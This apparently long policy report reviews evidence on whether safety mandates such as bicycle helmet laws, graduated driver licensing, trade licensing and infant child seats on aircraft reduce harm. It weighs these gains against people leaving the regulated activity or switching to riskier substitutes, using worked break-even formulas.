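Carpenter and Stehr (2010), in *Intended and Unintended Effects of Youth Bicycle Helmet Laws*, used two surveys, including one in which parents answered questions about nearly 116,000 children aged 5 to 15 between 1995 and 2000. After a helmet law took effect, the share of these children who always or almost always wore a helmet rose by 10.7 percentage points, and the share who had cycled in the past year fell by 3.0 percentage points.

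High-school students answered the second survey themselves, between 1991 and 2005. Among those aged 15 and under, cycling fell by 3.8 percentage points, while regular helmet wearing rose by only 0.6, indistinguishable from no change. For these teenagers, the law seems to have discouraged cycling more than it encouraged helmet use, much as Robinson had concluded about Australian children.

Carpenter and Stehr added a third comparison, between students young enough for the law to cover them and slightly older students in the same state, in case cycling was becoming less popular for other reasons in the states that passed laws. This triple-difference design gave a fall of 3.1 points. Without California, the estimate was 3.0 points but no longer statistically significant, so the result depends partly on one large state.

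These figures don't show whether children who kept cycling rode less often. From 1991 to 1997, the students also reported how many times they rode, and Carpenter and Stehr estimate that helmet laws reduced this by 2.3 rides a year, or 11% of the average of 21. This estimate is less precise because fewer states changed their laws in those years.

They also found that deaths of cyclists under 16 in crashes with motor vehicles fell by 19%, plus or minus about 14 percentage points. If bicycle helmets prevent deaths as well as motorcycle helmets do (34%), the extra helmet wearing would cut deaths by only about 4.4%. Including an 11% drop in riding brings the expected fall to about 15%, most of it from less cycling. If bicycle helmets are more effective than that, they would account for more of the fall.

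The 19% figure is also in some doubt, because later papers report the study's result differently. Carpenter and Stehr published the study in a journal as *Intended and Unintended Consequences of Youth Bicycle Helmet Laws* (2011). One later paper gives the fall in deaths as 19%, while another, which Carpenter co-wrote, gives it as about 9%.

Gillham and Rissel (2015), in *Children's cycling participation, injuries, fatalities and helmet legislation in the United States*, found no reduction in children's cycling deaths in states with helmet laws compared with states without them. They also found that cycling among children aged 7 to 17 declined between 1995 and 2012, as did injuries but not concussions. These trends are national, and children might have cycled less for many reasons, so the trends are weaker evidence about the laws than comparisons of states before and after adoption.

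### Fewer bicycle injuries, more scooter injuries

Children who stop cycling because of a helmet law may switch to other wheeled activities. In *Effects of Bicycle Helmet Laws on Children's Injuries*, Chatterji and Markowitz (2013) looked for this switch in emergency-department records from 141 hospitals in 42 states between 1991 and 2008. They also used a triple-difference design, comparing ages covered by the law with ages that were not, before and after the law, in states with and without one.

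The table gives their main results for ages 5 to 19. The average count is the number of injuries per hospital per year for each single year of age. Other wheeled sports are mainly scooters, skateboards and roller skates.

| Injury | Average count | Change after a helmet law |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle, head | 1.06 | −13.7% |
| Bicycle, rest of the body | 5.66 | −8.8% |
| Other wheeled sports, head | 0.28 | +25.5% |
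| Other wheeled sports, rest of the body | 3.29 | +10.0% |

Helmets cannot prevent broken wrists, so the 8.8% fall in other bicycle injuries must have another cause. If children were riding about 9% less, head injuries would have fallen by about 9% even if helmets had no effect, and helmets would account for only about 5 percentage points of the 13.7% fall in head injuries. The margin of error on the 13.7% is about ten points either way, so the effect of helmets could be zero or considerably larger than 5 points.

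Chatterji and Markowitz point out that safer riding would also reduce injuries to all parts of the body. A law might lead parents to keep children off busy streets, for example. But safer riding would not increase injuries on scooters and skateboards, so they favour the explanation that children switched to those. Injuries in skiing and skating, which are poor substitutes for cycling, did not change.

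Head injuries from other wheeled sports rose by a larger percentage than those from cycling fell, but far more children hurt their heads on bicycles. Applying these percentages to the average counts gives 0.145 fewer head injuries from cycling and 0.071 more from the other sports, so switching offset about half of the reduction. Chatterji and Markowitz estimate that head injuries from all these activities together fell by 6% and injuries of every kind by 2%, but neither estimate is statistically different from zero.

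### Canada, where cycling held up

The best evidence against a large drop in cycling comes from Canada, where some provinces require helmets for everyone and others only for children. *Do 'All-Age' Bicycle Helmet Laws Work?* (Carpenter and Warman, 2018) used health surveys of nearly 800,000 people between 1994 and 2014. Carpenter had earlier found, with Stehr, that American laws reduced cycling, so there is little reason to suspect him of looking for the opposite result.

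Laws for all ages raised the share of adult cyclists who always wore a helmet by about 20 percentage points. Carpenter and Warman found no consistent drop in how many adults cycled or for how long, and a small, statistically insignificant increase in cycling among 12- to 17-year-olds. Laws that covered only children may have reduced cycling among young people. They were associated with a fall of 2.4 percentage points in the share who cycled, about 5% of the earlier level, which is close to the American figure. This estimate was no longer statistically significant when the researchers allowed for the small number of provinces.

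The surveys asked consistently only about leisure cycling, so they could miss a drop in cycling to work. Carpenter and Warman estimate that leisure accounted for 89% of adults' cycling time in the years they could check, so the gap is minor in Canada, but it would be serious in a country where people mostly cycle for transport.

Enforcement may explain part of the contrast with Australia. Under a helmet law, someone who dislikes helmets can wear one anyway, stop cycling or ignore the law. Where the police rarely act, ignoring the law carries little risk, so fewer people need to wear a helmet or stop cycling. Many American laws punish a first offence with a verbal warning. Canadian police do write tickets, but adult helmet wearing rose by 20 percentage points there, compared with almost 60 in New South Wales. Supporters of helmet laws often cite Ontario as a place where cycling did not fall.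 Robinson writes that nobody enforced Ontario's law and that by 1999 helmet wearing had returned to its earlier level.

### How many cyclists leave for each new helmet

By De Jong's condition, a helmet law improves health only if e × q > μ × β, where e × q is the share of injury costs that helmets prevent, μ is the odds that a kilometre of cycling is lost, and β is the ratio of net health benefit to injury cost. Because μ is multiplied by β, even a modest loss of cycling can matter.

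The condition comes from following the riders who put on a helmet or give up because of the law. Suppose they rode m kilometres before it, each with a health benefit v and an accident rate λ, and that an accident costs c in health terms without a helmet and c* with one. If the law removes a proportion p of the kilometres, their net benefit goes from m(v − λc) to (1 − p)m(v − λc*). It rises if

(1 − p) × λ(c − c*) > p × (v − λc)

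Dividing both sides by (1 − p)λc gives de Jong's condition, since e × q equals (c − c*) ÷ c, μ equals p ÷ (1 − p) and β equals (v − λc) ÷ λc.

Suppose 10% of the affected cycling disappears and β is 20. Then μ is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 0.11, and μ × β is 2.2. Since e × q cannot exceed 1, the law would damage health even if helmets prevented every injury. With de Jong's optimistic value of 0.5 for e × q, the net loss is about three times the injury costs that helmets could have prevented in this group.

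A 10% fall in all cycling is a larger loss than a 10% fall in only the cycling affected by the law. With the Australian wearing rates that de Jong uses, 35% before the law and 84% after it, 100 kilometres of cycling would fall to 90, of which 75.6 would be helmeted. The law would then add 40.6 helmeted kilometres and reduce total cycling by 10, so μ would be 10/40.6, or about 0.25. De Jong gives a slightly higher figure of 0.28 for this example.

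In these terms, μ is the number of kilometres lost for each kilometre that gains a helmet. Robinson's ratios of 15 and 2.2 are estimates of μ if we count children instead of kilometres and assume that nobody who already wore a helmet stopped cycling. The American and Canadian surveys also give rough values. In the American survey of parents, 3.0 in every 100 children stopped cycling while 10.7 more wore helmets regularly, a ratio of 0.28. The last column below divides 0.5 by each ratio to show how low β would have to be for the law to improve health.

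| Group | Cyclists lost per additional helmet wearer (μ) | Law improves health only if β is below |
|---|---|---|
| Melbourne children, first year | 15 | 0.03 |
| New South Wales children, first year | 2.2 | 0.23 |
| New South Wales children, second year | 4.7 | 0.11 |
| American children aged 5 to 15 | 0.28 | 1.8 |
| Canadians aged 12 to 17, laws for children only | 0.23 | 2.2 |

There is no reliable evidence that cycling fell under Canadian laws that covered all ages, so μ may be zero, in which case the law passes the test at any value of β.

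De Jong estimates β for each country from cyclist deaths per kilometre. His values range from 1.3 in Italy, where cycling is dangerous, to 30 in the Netherlands, and his lower value for the United States is 2.3. With these values, even the small American drop in cycling would make the law narrowly fail his test. The drop shown in the Australian counts would make it fail in almost any country.

### Whether lost cycling is lost exercise

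All of this assumes that someone who gives up a bicycle ride gets no exercise in its place. If people instead replace a share s of the lost benefit with other exercise, de Jong's condition becomes

e × q > μ × β × (1 − s)

In the example with a 10% loss and a β of 20, the law improves health if people replace more than about 78% of what they lose. For American children, with a μ of 0.28 and a β of 2.3, the threshold is only about 22%.

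Replacement on that scale is plausible for children. Carpenter and Stehr found no evidence that helmet laws reduced hard exercise, strength training, exercise to control weight or membership of sports teams. The extra injuries on scooters and skateboards also suggest that some children found another way to be active. The survey questions they used are too coarse to detect the loss of two or three bicycle rides a year, but a loss that small can't do much harm to a child's health.

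De Jong, however, says he is writing about cycling as everyday transport, and he doubts that adults who commute by bicycle in the Netherlands or China would start going to the gym if a law put them off cycling. Carpenter and Warman found that in winter, Canadian adults under all-age laws cycled less and exercised more at home, with no meaningful change in weight. But their cycling hardly fell over the full year, so this is weak evidence of what would happen to people who stopped cycling to work every day.

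Høye adds that the people a law deters tend to have the highest injury risk and to gain the least health from cycling. If so, de Jong overstates the loss by using an average rider, because β is lower for those who stop cycling than for cyclists in general. Switching to driving would increase the loss, and de Jong shows that counting the environmental harm from driving has the same effect as raising β.

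### Where the two sides agree

Supporters and critics of helmet laws agree that the laws increase helmet wearing, at least when enforced, and that cyclists suffer fewer head injuries afterwards. Even de Jong, whose model the laws' supporters reject, assumes that a properly fitted helmet protects its wearer. The two sides disagree about how many people stop cycling, for how long, and what they do instead. Høye, who is more favourable to the laws than Robinson or de Jong, describes the evidence on whether the laws deter cycling as mixed.

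A survey could settle most of these questions if it repeatedly recorded how far the same people, or comparable samples, had cycled, whether they wore a helmet, and what other exercise and travel they had done. It would need to start several years before a law, continue several years after it, and also cover a similar place that never passed one. The Canadian surveys come closest, but they measure time spent on leisure cycling and cover laws that changed behaviour less than Australia's did. The Australian counts cover strictly enforced laws but have no proper comparison. A matching pair of bridge counters in a city without a helmet law would at least have shown how much of Perth's 35% fall was due to the law.

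## Licensing: delayed entry, fewer practitioners and unlicensed activity

Licensing can delay entry because applicants may have to reach a certain age, take lessons and pass a test before starting. A helmet law doesn't cause this delay, since people can comply immediately by putting on a helmet. Governments license drivers, electricians and midwives, and some proposals would extend licensing to companies that develop advanced AI.

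A licence can reduce harm by keeping some people out of the activity, making others start later, and possibly making those it admits more competent. The first two effects reduce exposure, while greater competence reduces the risk per unit of exposure. The difference matters because people who start later still go through a beginner's dangerous first months, whereas a driver who has become more competent should stay safer.

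### Graduated driver licensing

Most of the evidence comes from graduated driver licensing, which gives teenagers driving privileges in stages. According to IIHS, an American road-safety institute funded by insurers, New Zealand introduced it in 1987, Florida adopted it in 1996, and every American state now has some version.

Learners may drive only under supervision, and most states require them to hold a permit for at least six months. After passing a road test, teenagers get an intermediate licence, which lets them drive alone but bans late-night driving, carrying several teenage passengers, or both. The last stage is a full licence. In most states the rules apply only to people under 18, so anyone who waits until 18 can skip most of them.

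*Driving exposure and crash incidence density*, a 2010 conference paper, shows why the timing matters. It splits the rate of fatal crashes per person into miles driven and fatal crashes per mile, using American data from 2008. The figures below are relative to people aged 25 to 54, whose value is 1.

| Age | Miles driven per person | Fatal crashes per mile | Fatal crashes per person |
|---|---|---|---|
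| 16 | 0.13 | 6.4 | 0.82 |
| 17 | 0.30 | 4.3 | 1.31 |
| 18 | 0.67 | 2.8 | 1.84 |

The last column is the product of the other two, apart from rounding. Sixteen-year-olds had by far the most fatal crashes per mile, but they drove so little that they had fewer per person than adults. Eighteen-year-olds had less than half as many per mile as 16-year-olds but drove five times as far.

### Less driving or better driving

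Earlier studies had shown that young teenagers had fewer crashes under graduated licensing, but not whether they drove better or just drove less. The national travel survey was of limited use for answering this because it ran only every five years and included few teenagers in each state. Counts of licence holders were also of limited use because teenagers moved from one type of licence to another month by month.

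Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway (2010), in *Behavioral impact of graduated driver licensing on teenage driving risk and exposure*, estimated both teenagers' driving risk and their exposure from crash records. They adapted a method that Levitt and Porter had used to study drunk drivers. Their version relies on the fact that a two-car crash can involve two teenage drivers, two adult drivers or one of each.

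Let N be the number of teenage drivers on the road for each adult driver, and let θ be a teenager's chance of causing a crash relative to an adult's. If drivers mix evenly, the three kinds of crash occur in these proportions:

two teenagers : one of each : two adults = N²θ : N(1 + θ) : 1

N is squared in the first term because two teenagers have to meet. The middle term contains 1 + θ because either driver can cause the crash. The crash counts give two ratios, which are enough to find both N and θ as long as teenagers are the riskier drivers.

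A hypothetical state has one teenage driver for every ten adults, and teenagers are three times as likely to cause a crash. The table shows what happens if a law halves either the amount of teenage driving or its riskiness.

| | Two adults | One of each | Two teenagers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 10,000 | 4,000 | 300 |
| Half as much teenage driving | 10,000 | 2,000 | 75 |
| Teenage driving half as risky | 10,000 | 2,500 | 150 |

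Halving the amount teenagers drive cuts crashes between them to a quarter of the previous number, while halving the risk cuts them only to half. An analyst can therefore distinguish less driving from lower risk without mileage data.

Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway applied the method to police-reported crashes in 12 states from 1990 to 2005. They found that graduated licensing reduced crashes among 15- to 17-year-olds by limiting how much they drove, rather than by making them drive better. In an earlier working paper (2008), they estimated that teenage driving fell by 5% during the day and 16% at night, relative to adult driving, while the change in riskiness was not statistically significant. Night driving by teenagers fell by 56% under programmes rated "good" on IIHS's criteria, compared with 13% under those rated "fair".

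As a check, they repeated the analysis with 18- and 19-year-olds included among the teenagers. The rules did not apply to those ages, so including them should have reduced the estimated effect. Under "good" programmes, the estimate fell from 56% to 12%.

The weak point is the assumption that drivers mix evenly. Teenagers drive to the same schools at the same times, so they meet each other more often than they would by chance. On average, a state in the data had 88,320 crashes a year between two adults, 10,074 between an adult and a teenager, and 714 between two teenagers. Given the first two numbers, the formula yields at most about 287 crashes between teenagers, whatever the values of N and θ, so mixing cannot be even across the data as a whole.

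Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway made this assumption only within each state, year and hour of the day, treating weekends separately. They found it reassuring that coarser divisions gave similar results, but this is only partly reassuring because coarser divisions probably break the assumption too. A constant bias would largely cancel out when they compared driving with and without a law. However, limits on night driving and teenage passengers could change how often teenagers meet on the road, and so change the bias.

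### Fewer fatal crashes at 16, more at 18

If graduated licensing mostly postpones driving, some of the crashes it prevents at 16 may happen later. Masten, Foss and Marshall (2011) tested this in *Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers*, using fatal crashes in every state from 1986 to 2007. They measured crashes per capita, so their figures reflect both how many teenagers drove and how safely they drove.

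The table shows the rate of fatal crashes under graduated licensing divided by the rate without any of its main elements, with 95% confidence intervals. Stronger programmes limited both night driving and passengers, while weaker ones limited only one. The figures for weaker programmes come from a manuscript of the paper included in Masten's dissertation, *National Study of Teen Driver Licensing Systems and Graduated Driver Licensing Program* (Masten, 2011).

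| Age | Stronger programmes | Weaker programmes |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.74 (0.65–0.84) | 0.84 (0.75–0.94) |
| 17 | 0.91 (0.83–1.01) | 0.98 (0.92–1.04) |
| 18 | 1.12 (1.01–1.23) | 1.10 (1.03–1.18) |
| 19 | 1.05 (0.98–1.13) | 1.00 (0.92–1.08) |
| 16 to 19 combined | 0.97 (0.92–1.03) | 0.99 (0.95–1.03) |

Under stronger programmes, 16-year-olds were involved in 26% fewer fatal crashes and 18-year-olds in 12% more. For all four ages combined, the estimate is a 3% fall, with an interval from an 8% fall to a 3% rise.

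The manuscript converts these ratios into numbers of drivers in fatal crashes between 1996 and 2007. Graduated licensing was associated with 1,780 fewer at ages 16 and 17 and 1,343 more at 18 and 19, a net reduction of 437. An evaluation limited to ages 16 and 17 would have missed the later increase, which offset about three-quarters of the reduction. The calculation uses every estimate, including those that were not statistically significant, so the net figure is much less certain than it looks.

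Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Association of Graduated Driver Licensing With Driver, Non-Driver, and Total Fatalities*, counted deaths among teenage passengers, pedestrians and cyclists as well as drivers. Total road deaths fell by 11% among 16-year-olds and did not change among 17-year-olds. It is therefore unlikely that 16-year-olds who were kept from driving died instead as passengers, pedestrians or cyclists. But Zhu and colleagues did not include 18-year-olds, so their result does not answer the question Masten, Foss and Marshall raised.

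### Why fatal crashes might rise at 18

One explanation is that some teenagers wait until 18 to avoid the rules, so more 18-year-old drivers are beginners. Masten considered this the most likely cause. In California, fewer people got licences at 16 and 17 after graduated licensing began, and more got them at 18 and 19. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2014) cites an estimate that a third of new young drivers in the United States get their licences at 18 or later.

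The shift would have to be fairly large to explain the whole increase. If 18-year-old beginners had twice the fatal crash rate of 18-year-olds who had already driven for two years, the share of beginners would have to grow from, say, 20% to 34% to raise the average rate by 12%. There are no reliable national figures on licensing ages to show whether this happened. *Unlicensed driving among young drivers in North Carolina* (Wang, Foss and Goodwin, 2022) cites a study by Vaca and colleagues that found no evidence that graduated licensing delays licensing, and several others in which money and access to a car were much more important reasons for waiting.

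People who wait may also differ from those who start at 16, for example by being poorer or having less need to drive. Masten mentions a study in which drivers licensed at 16 crashed less often after graduated licensing began, but those licensed at 17 did not.

Another explanation is that teenagers who drive less at 16 and 17 have less experience when the restrictions end. *Outcomes of Variability in Teen Driving Experience and Exposure*, a National Academies report (2025), offers some support from studies that recorded teenagers as they drove. In a sample of 82 from Virginia, the half who practised more as learners averaged 53 hours, compared with 17 for the others, and had fewer crashes and near-crashes per hour once they drove alone.

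However, boys who had practised more had a higher rate in their first months of driving alone. In a second sample of 55 teenagers, those who drove more in their first six months alone had a lower rate during those months but a higher rate afterwards. Families also decide how much their children practise, and careful parents may insist on more.

One result in Masten's dissertation fits badly with the lost-practice explanation. After allowing for other rules, states that required 50 to 60 hours of supervised driving had 11% more fatal crashes among 16- to 19-year-olds than states with no such requirement. Masten called his findings on supervised hours surprising. He found no such increase among drivers aged 40 to 59, whose crashes the rule should not affect, so the result may not be due to generally worse road safety in those states. It would still be unreasonable to conclude that practice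 is harmful.

The rise among 18-year-olds could also be due to chance. Its interval under stronger programmes starts at 1.01, and the rise appears only after adjusting for influences such as long-term trends and crashes among older drivers. Before adjustment, the rate was lower under graduated licensing at every age. *Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers*, a national study from 2010, found 30% fewer fatal crashes at ages 15 to 17 under laws rated "good" than under laws rated "poor". According to Masten, its estimates for 18-year-olds were a 4% fall under "good" laws and a 3% rise under "fair" ones, neither statistically reliable.

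*Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20* reports that Fell and colleagues also found higher fatal crash rates at 18. This supports the earlier finding, but both teams studied American fatal crashes, so their results are not fully independent. Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway's results are mixed. Their working paper suggested that 18- to 20-year-olds who had been through graduated licensing were 25% less risky at night, but the published version concluded that driving did not improve later.

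A small increase at 18 therefore seems more likely than none, and waiting for a licence probably explains part of it. In a statement from the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health (2011), Foss pointed out that stronger programmes saved many more 16-year-olds than weaker ones without a correspondingly larger rise at 18. This favours stronger programmes, whatever the cause of the rise.

A comparison with places where teenagers cannot avoid the rules by waiting until 18 could distinguish between the explanations. New Jersey is the only American state whose rules also cover older beginners. In Australia, graduated licensing typically covers all applicants under 25 (Senserrick, Boufous and colleagues, 2018, *Associations between graduated driver licensing and road trauma reductions*). The increase should appear in these places if lost practice is the cause, but not if people wait until 18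 only to escape the rules.

### Whether training makes safer drivers

Licensing may still affect competence. In Ohio, applicants under 18 must take 24 hours of classes and 8 hours of professional driving lessons, practise for another 50 hours, and hold a permit for at least six months. Applicants aged 18 or over can go straight to the road test. Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2022), in *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, followed 136,643 people under 25 who first took the road test in 2018.

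| Age | Failed first road test | Crashes per 1,000 drivers in first year |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 21.6% | 129.7 |
| 17 | 30.9% | 158.3 |
| 18 | 37.5% | 179.9 |
| 19–20 | 44.2% | 156.2 |
| 21–24 | 43.5% | 130.5 |

Drivers who got their licences at 16 had fewer crashes than those who got them at 18. After adjustment for neighbourhood income and education, time with a permit and test performance, the difference was 27% in the first two months and 19% over the first year. Adjusting for test performance may hide some of the benefit of training, because training should improve test performance.

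The test results are clearer evidence of competence than the crash rates, because limits on night driving and passengers could explain why 16-year-olds crash less but not why they pass the test more often. But pass rates are poor predictors of crashes at older ages. People aged 21 to 24 failed about twice as often as 16-year-olds and then had almost the same crash rate.

The study cannot show how much of the difference is due to training. Walshe and colleagues acknowledge that almost nobody aged 18 or over took the lessons, so they could not compare trained and untrained drivers of the same age. They also had no data on how far people drove.

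A trial in DeKalb, Georgia, reported in 1983, compared trained and untrained teenagers. A later analysis found that training cut crashes by 13.1% in the first six months, but the benefit did not last through the following year or two. Walshe and colleagues also describe a general objection to training requirements. Training can help teenagers get licences sooner, so a course that makes each new driver safer could still increase crashes by putting more new drivers on the road.

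Better evidence may come from Pennsylvania, where researchers in the DRIVER study plan to randomly assign 999 learners to professional lessons, an online course on spotting hazards or an unrelated online course. They will track crashes for six months after the learners get their licences, according to the study's protocol, *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training*. All participants will be 16 or 17 and subject to graduated licensing, so differences between the groups should reflect the training rather than the restrictions.

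### Driving without a licence

Some people who don't qualify for a licence drive anyway. Surveys may undercount them because people may not admit to breaking the law. Crash records overstate their share of traffic because unlicensed drivers are more likely to crash.

Wang and colleagues avoided part of this problem by looking at drivers who had not caused their crash. They used about 90,000 two-car crashes in North Carolina from 1991 to 2016 in which police blamed only one driver and the other was 16 or 17. The blameless drivers were involved by chance, so they should be roughly a random sample of teenagers on the road. Checking their names against licence records gives the share of teenage driving that is unlicensed.

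The share of drivers who were unlicensed averaged 1.2% at age 16 and 1.7% at age 17. Between the five years before graduated licensing began and the five years after, it stayed at 1.3% for 16-year-olds and rose from 1.7% to 2.0% for 17-year-olds. After adjustment for race and neighbourhood income, the odds that a 17-year-old driver was unlicensed rose by 27% (95% confidence interval 5% to 54%), but this amounts to only about three more unlicensed drivers per thousand drivers of that age. The share later returned to its earlier level.

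Unlicensed driving was more common in some groups, making up 3.3% of driving by Black 16- and 17-year-olds and 2.9% of driving by teenagers from the poorest quarter of neighbourhoods over the same ten years. Both shares are small, but evasion seems to be concentrated among people who find the requirements hardest to meet.

The estimates have errors in both directions. A teenager with a licence from another state would count as unlicensed, and an unlicensed driver who left before the police arrived would be missed. The estimates also cover only one state, and only people who had never held a licence there.

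Breaking the conditions of a licence seems to be far more common than driving without one. In a California survey cited by Zhu and colleagues, 44% of teenagers had broken the limit on night driving and 31% the limit on passengers. Many others drove earlier in the day or rode with an adult. Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway's estimates include these violations, because a teenager who drives illegally at night can still appear in the crash records.

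### Electricians and midwives

Licensing a trade affects customers as well as practitioners. If a strict exam reduces the number of electricians, prices will tend to rise, and some householders will do their own wiring or hire someone unlicensed. Total harm can then increase even if licensed work becomes safer.

In *Occupational Restrictions and the Quality of Service Received*, Carroll and Gaston (1981) compared American states. They found that stricter licensing was associated with fewer electricians per capita, which was in turn associated with more accidental electrocutions. Deaths in the whole population are a good measure because they include those caused by amateur wiring.

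But comparing states cannot show that licensing caused the deaths. States with few electricians may be more rural or have older wiring, and states with many electrocutions may tighten their rules in response. The death counts also don't record who did the wiring or whether faulty wiring was involved. The result is consistent with householders doing dangerous work themselves, but Carroll and Gaston did not observe this.

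Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) found the opposite for midwives in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, estimating that licensing reduced maternal deaths by roughly 7%. American states and cities introduced midwifery laws at different times between 1900 and 1940, so the researchers could compare changes in places that had just adopted licensing with changes in places that had not. Permanent differences between states cannot explain the result, but places that licensed midwives might have improved other health services at the same time.

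A 7% fall in deaths among all mothers implies a larger fall among those the laws affected. If midwives attended a third of births, and those births were on average as risky as the rest, deaths among their patients would have to fall by about 21% to produce the overall decline. A fall of that size is plausible for a period when infection killed many women after childbirth and cleaner practice could prevent much of it.

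The total number of deaths includes women who switched to a doctor or gave birth without help, so it measures the population effect of licensing. It does not show how much of any effect came from midwives becoming more competent, the least competent midwives ceasing to work, or more women going to doctors. A woman who could not find a midwife might have had a doctor nearby, but a householder who can't find an electrician may have no alternative to doing the work himself.

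## Substitution into riskier activities and products

Some people who leave a regulated activity turn to a more dangerous one, such as doing their own wiring instead of hiring an electrician. The number who can leave before total harm rises depends on how much risk the safeguard removes, how many of those who leave take up the substitute, and how dangerous the substitute is.

### The break-even formula

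Suppose each participant faces a risk r before the mandate, and the safeguard removes a share e of it. Anyone who stays then faces a risk of (1 − e) × r. The mandate causes a share d of participants to leave. Of those, a share m takes up a substitute with risk q, and the others do nothing that carries a similar risk.

Before the mandate, harm per original participant was r. Afterwards it is

(1 − d) × (1 − e) × r + d × m × q

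Harm has risen if this exceeds r. Collecting the terms that contain d gives

d × (m × q − (1 − e) × r) > e × r

The right-hand side is the harm that the safeguard would prevent if everyone stayed. The left-hand side is the harm that leavers add, measured against the lower risk they would have faced by staying. Dividing by the bracket gives the break-even diversion:

d = e × r ÷ (m × q − (1 − e) × r)

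If r is 1, e is 0.5, m is 0.8 and q is 5, the break-even diversion is 0.5 ÷ (4 − 0.5), or about 14%. A safeguard that halves the risk would therefore do more harm than good if more than about one in seven participants left.

The division works only if the bracket is positive. If m × q is less than (1 − e) × r, people who leave are on average safer than people who stay, so total harm falls however many leave. If the bracket is positive but m × q is less than r, the answer is above 100%, which means that no amount of diversion would raise total harm. A mandate can therefore increase total harm through substitution only if leavers face more risk on average after leaving than they did before the mandate.

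The table changes one number at a time in the example.

| Change to the example | Break-even diversion |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Safeguard removes 90% of the risk | 23% |
| Safeguard removes 10% of the risk | 3% |
| Only 40% of leavers take up the substitute | 33% |
| Substitute is twice as risky as the original activity | 45% |
| Substitute is 50 times as risky | 1.3% |

The threshold is low when the safeguard is weak or the substitute is very dangerous. Both r and q must include everyone at risk, which matters a great deal when the safeguard protects one person but the substitute endangers a whole family.

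### Child seats on aircraft

In the United States, a child under two may fly on an adult's lap without a ticket. In 1990, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, began recommending that infants be required to travel in child seats. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which makes the rules, has refused to require this. It agrees that infants are safer in child seats, but argues that parents who had to buy another ticket would sometimes drive instead, and that driving is much more dangerous than flying.

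In *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children*, Newman, Johnston and Grossman (2003) calculated how many families would have to drive instead of fly for a mandate to increase total deaths. They first estimated how many deaths child seats could prevent. From 1982 to 2001, 27.7 passengers died per 100 million boardings on US airlines. About 30% of those deaths were in crashes with survivors, and the researchers assumed that a seat could save an infant only in such crashes. They also assumed that a restrained infant in these crashes had half the average passenger's risk of death, and that an unrestrained infant had 2.5 times the restrained infant's risk. With 6.5 million infant boardings a year, child seats would prevent about 0.4 deaths a year, or between 0.05 and 1.6 under the most extreme assumptions.

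Newman and colleagues then estimated the danger of driving. A family that switched from flying to driving would drive an extra 300 miles for each boarding it gave up. They raised the national average of 1.5 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles by half because a family car carries more people than the average car, then multiplied the result by 0.3 because parents with a baby in the car tend to be sober, around 30 years old and on relatively safe roads.

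These inputs fit the break-even formula if each family counts as one participant. Per 100 million boardings, families of three would suffer about 89 deaths if they flew with the infant on a lap, 83 if they flew with the infant in a seat, and 198 if they drove. The seat prevents about 6 deaths, and driving instead of flying with the seat adds about 115. Dividing the first number by the second, before rounding, gives a break-even rate of 5.4%, the researchers' main estimate.

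The child seat cuts the infant's risk of death in a survivable crash by 60%, but it cuts the total risk to the infant and both parents by only 7%. Most deaths happen in crashes that nobody survives, and the seat does not protect the parents.

Newman and colleagues concluded that a mandate would probably cause more deaths than it prevented if more than 5% to 10% of families switched to driving, and that this threshold was unlikely to be above 15%. The threshold depends heavily on how far and how safely families drive. If the family drove 200 miles per boarding instead of 300, it would be about 13%, and below 135 miles driving would be safer than flying. If parents drove no more safely than the average American, the threshold would fall to about 1%.

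These percentages count only families that drive, so m is 1. Some families would instead cancel the trip, which removes their flying risk without adding any driving risk. If 60% of the families that gave up flying drove and the rest stayed home, the break-even diversion would be about 17% of all families.

The mandate looks expensive even if no families switch from flying to driving. Infants made about 2.6 million round trips by air a year. If each cost an extra $200, families would spend $520 million a year to prevent 0.4 deaths, or about $1.3 billion per death prevented. Newman and colleagues did not count nonfatal injuries, including those from turbulence, but expected that doing so would strengthen the case against a mandate, because serious injuries on the road are about 80 times as common as deaths.

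### The FAA's estimate of 72 extra deaths

Newman and colleagues did not predict how many families would drive. In 1995, the FAA had used an economic model to estimate that about 20% would. The FAA's *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011) used lower figures and predicted 72 additional deaths over ten years.

The agency calculated that the average party with an infant would pay 45% more to fly under a child-seat mandate. It then assumed that a third of families would drive instead on trips of up to 500 miles, 22% on trips of 500 to 749 miles, 15% on trips of 750 to 999 miles and 5% on trips of 1,000 to 1,499 miles. Overall, 14.2% of families would switch to driving, adding 6.4 billion vehicle miles over ten years. At 11.3 deaths per billion miles, the extra driving would cause 72 deaths. The agency expected the mandate to save at most one infant over the same period, because child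 seats could have saved only three in the previous 32 years and none in the last 17.

If 14.2% diversion causes 72 deaths and the seats save one life, the break-even diversion is about 0.2%, or one family in 500. This is far lower than Newman and colleagues' 5.4%, mainly because flying had become much safer. Between 1987 and 1994, 25 people died per 100 million airline occupants, compared with 0.3 in the four years before the FAA's estimate. As the original activity gets safer, the same safeguard prevents fewer deaths and the substitute becomes relatively more dangerous.

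The death rate in this calculation is probably somewhat too high. The FAA multiplied the road death rate by 0.53 to allow for careful family drivers, citing Newman and colleagues. In their paper, however, 0.53 is the adjustment for driving on rural interstate highways, which the agency had already made. Their adjustments for the driver's age and sobriety were 0.7 and 0.6, or 0.42 together. Using 0.42 would reduce the 72 deaths to about 57, which makes little difference to the conclusion.

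The diversion rates are much more doubtful, because the agency assumed them. It started from the fact that Americans make 95% of trips under 500 miles by road, and thought that diverting a third of the remaining flyers might be an underestimate. But families who still fly such distances have already chosen not to drive, perhaps because they are in a hurry or hate long drives with a baby, so the habits of people who drive are weak evidence of what these families would do. The FAA also cited research in which short-haul air travel was very sensitive to price. A traveller who gives up an expensive flight might stay at home, though, and the agency admitted that nobody had established how readily travellers switch from planes to cars.

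### The safety board's objections

NTSB staff criticized this kind of reasoning in *Analysis of Diversion to Automobile* (2004), arguing that there was no evidence on how families would respond to the extra cost and that airline crashes were too rare to support predictions.

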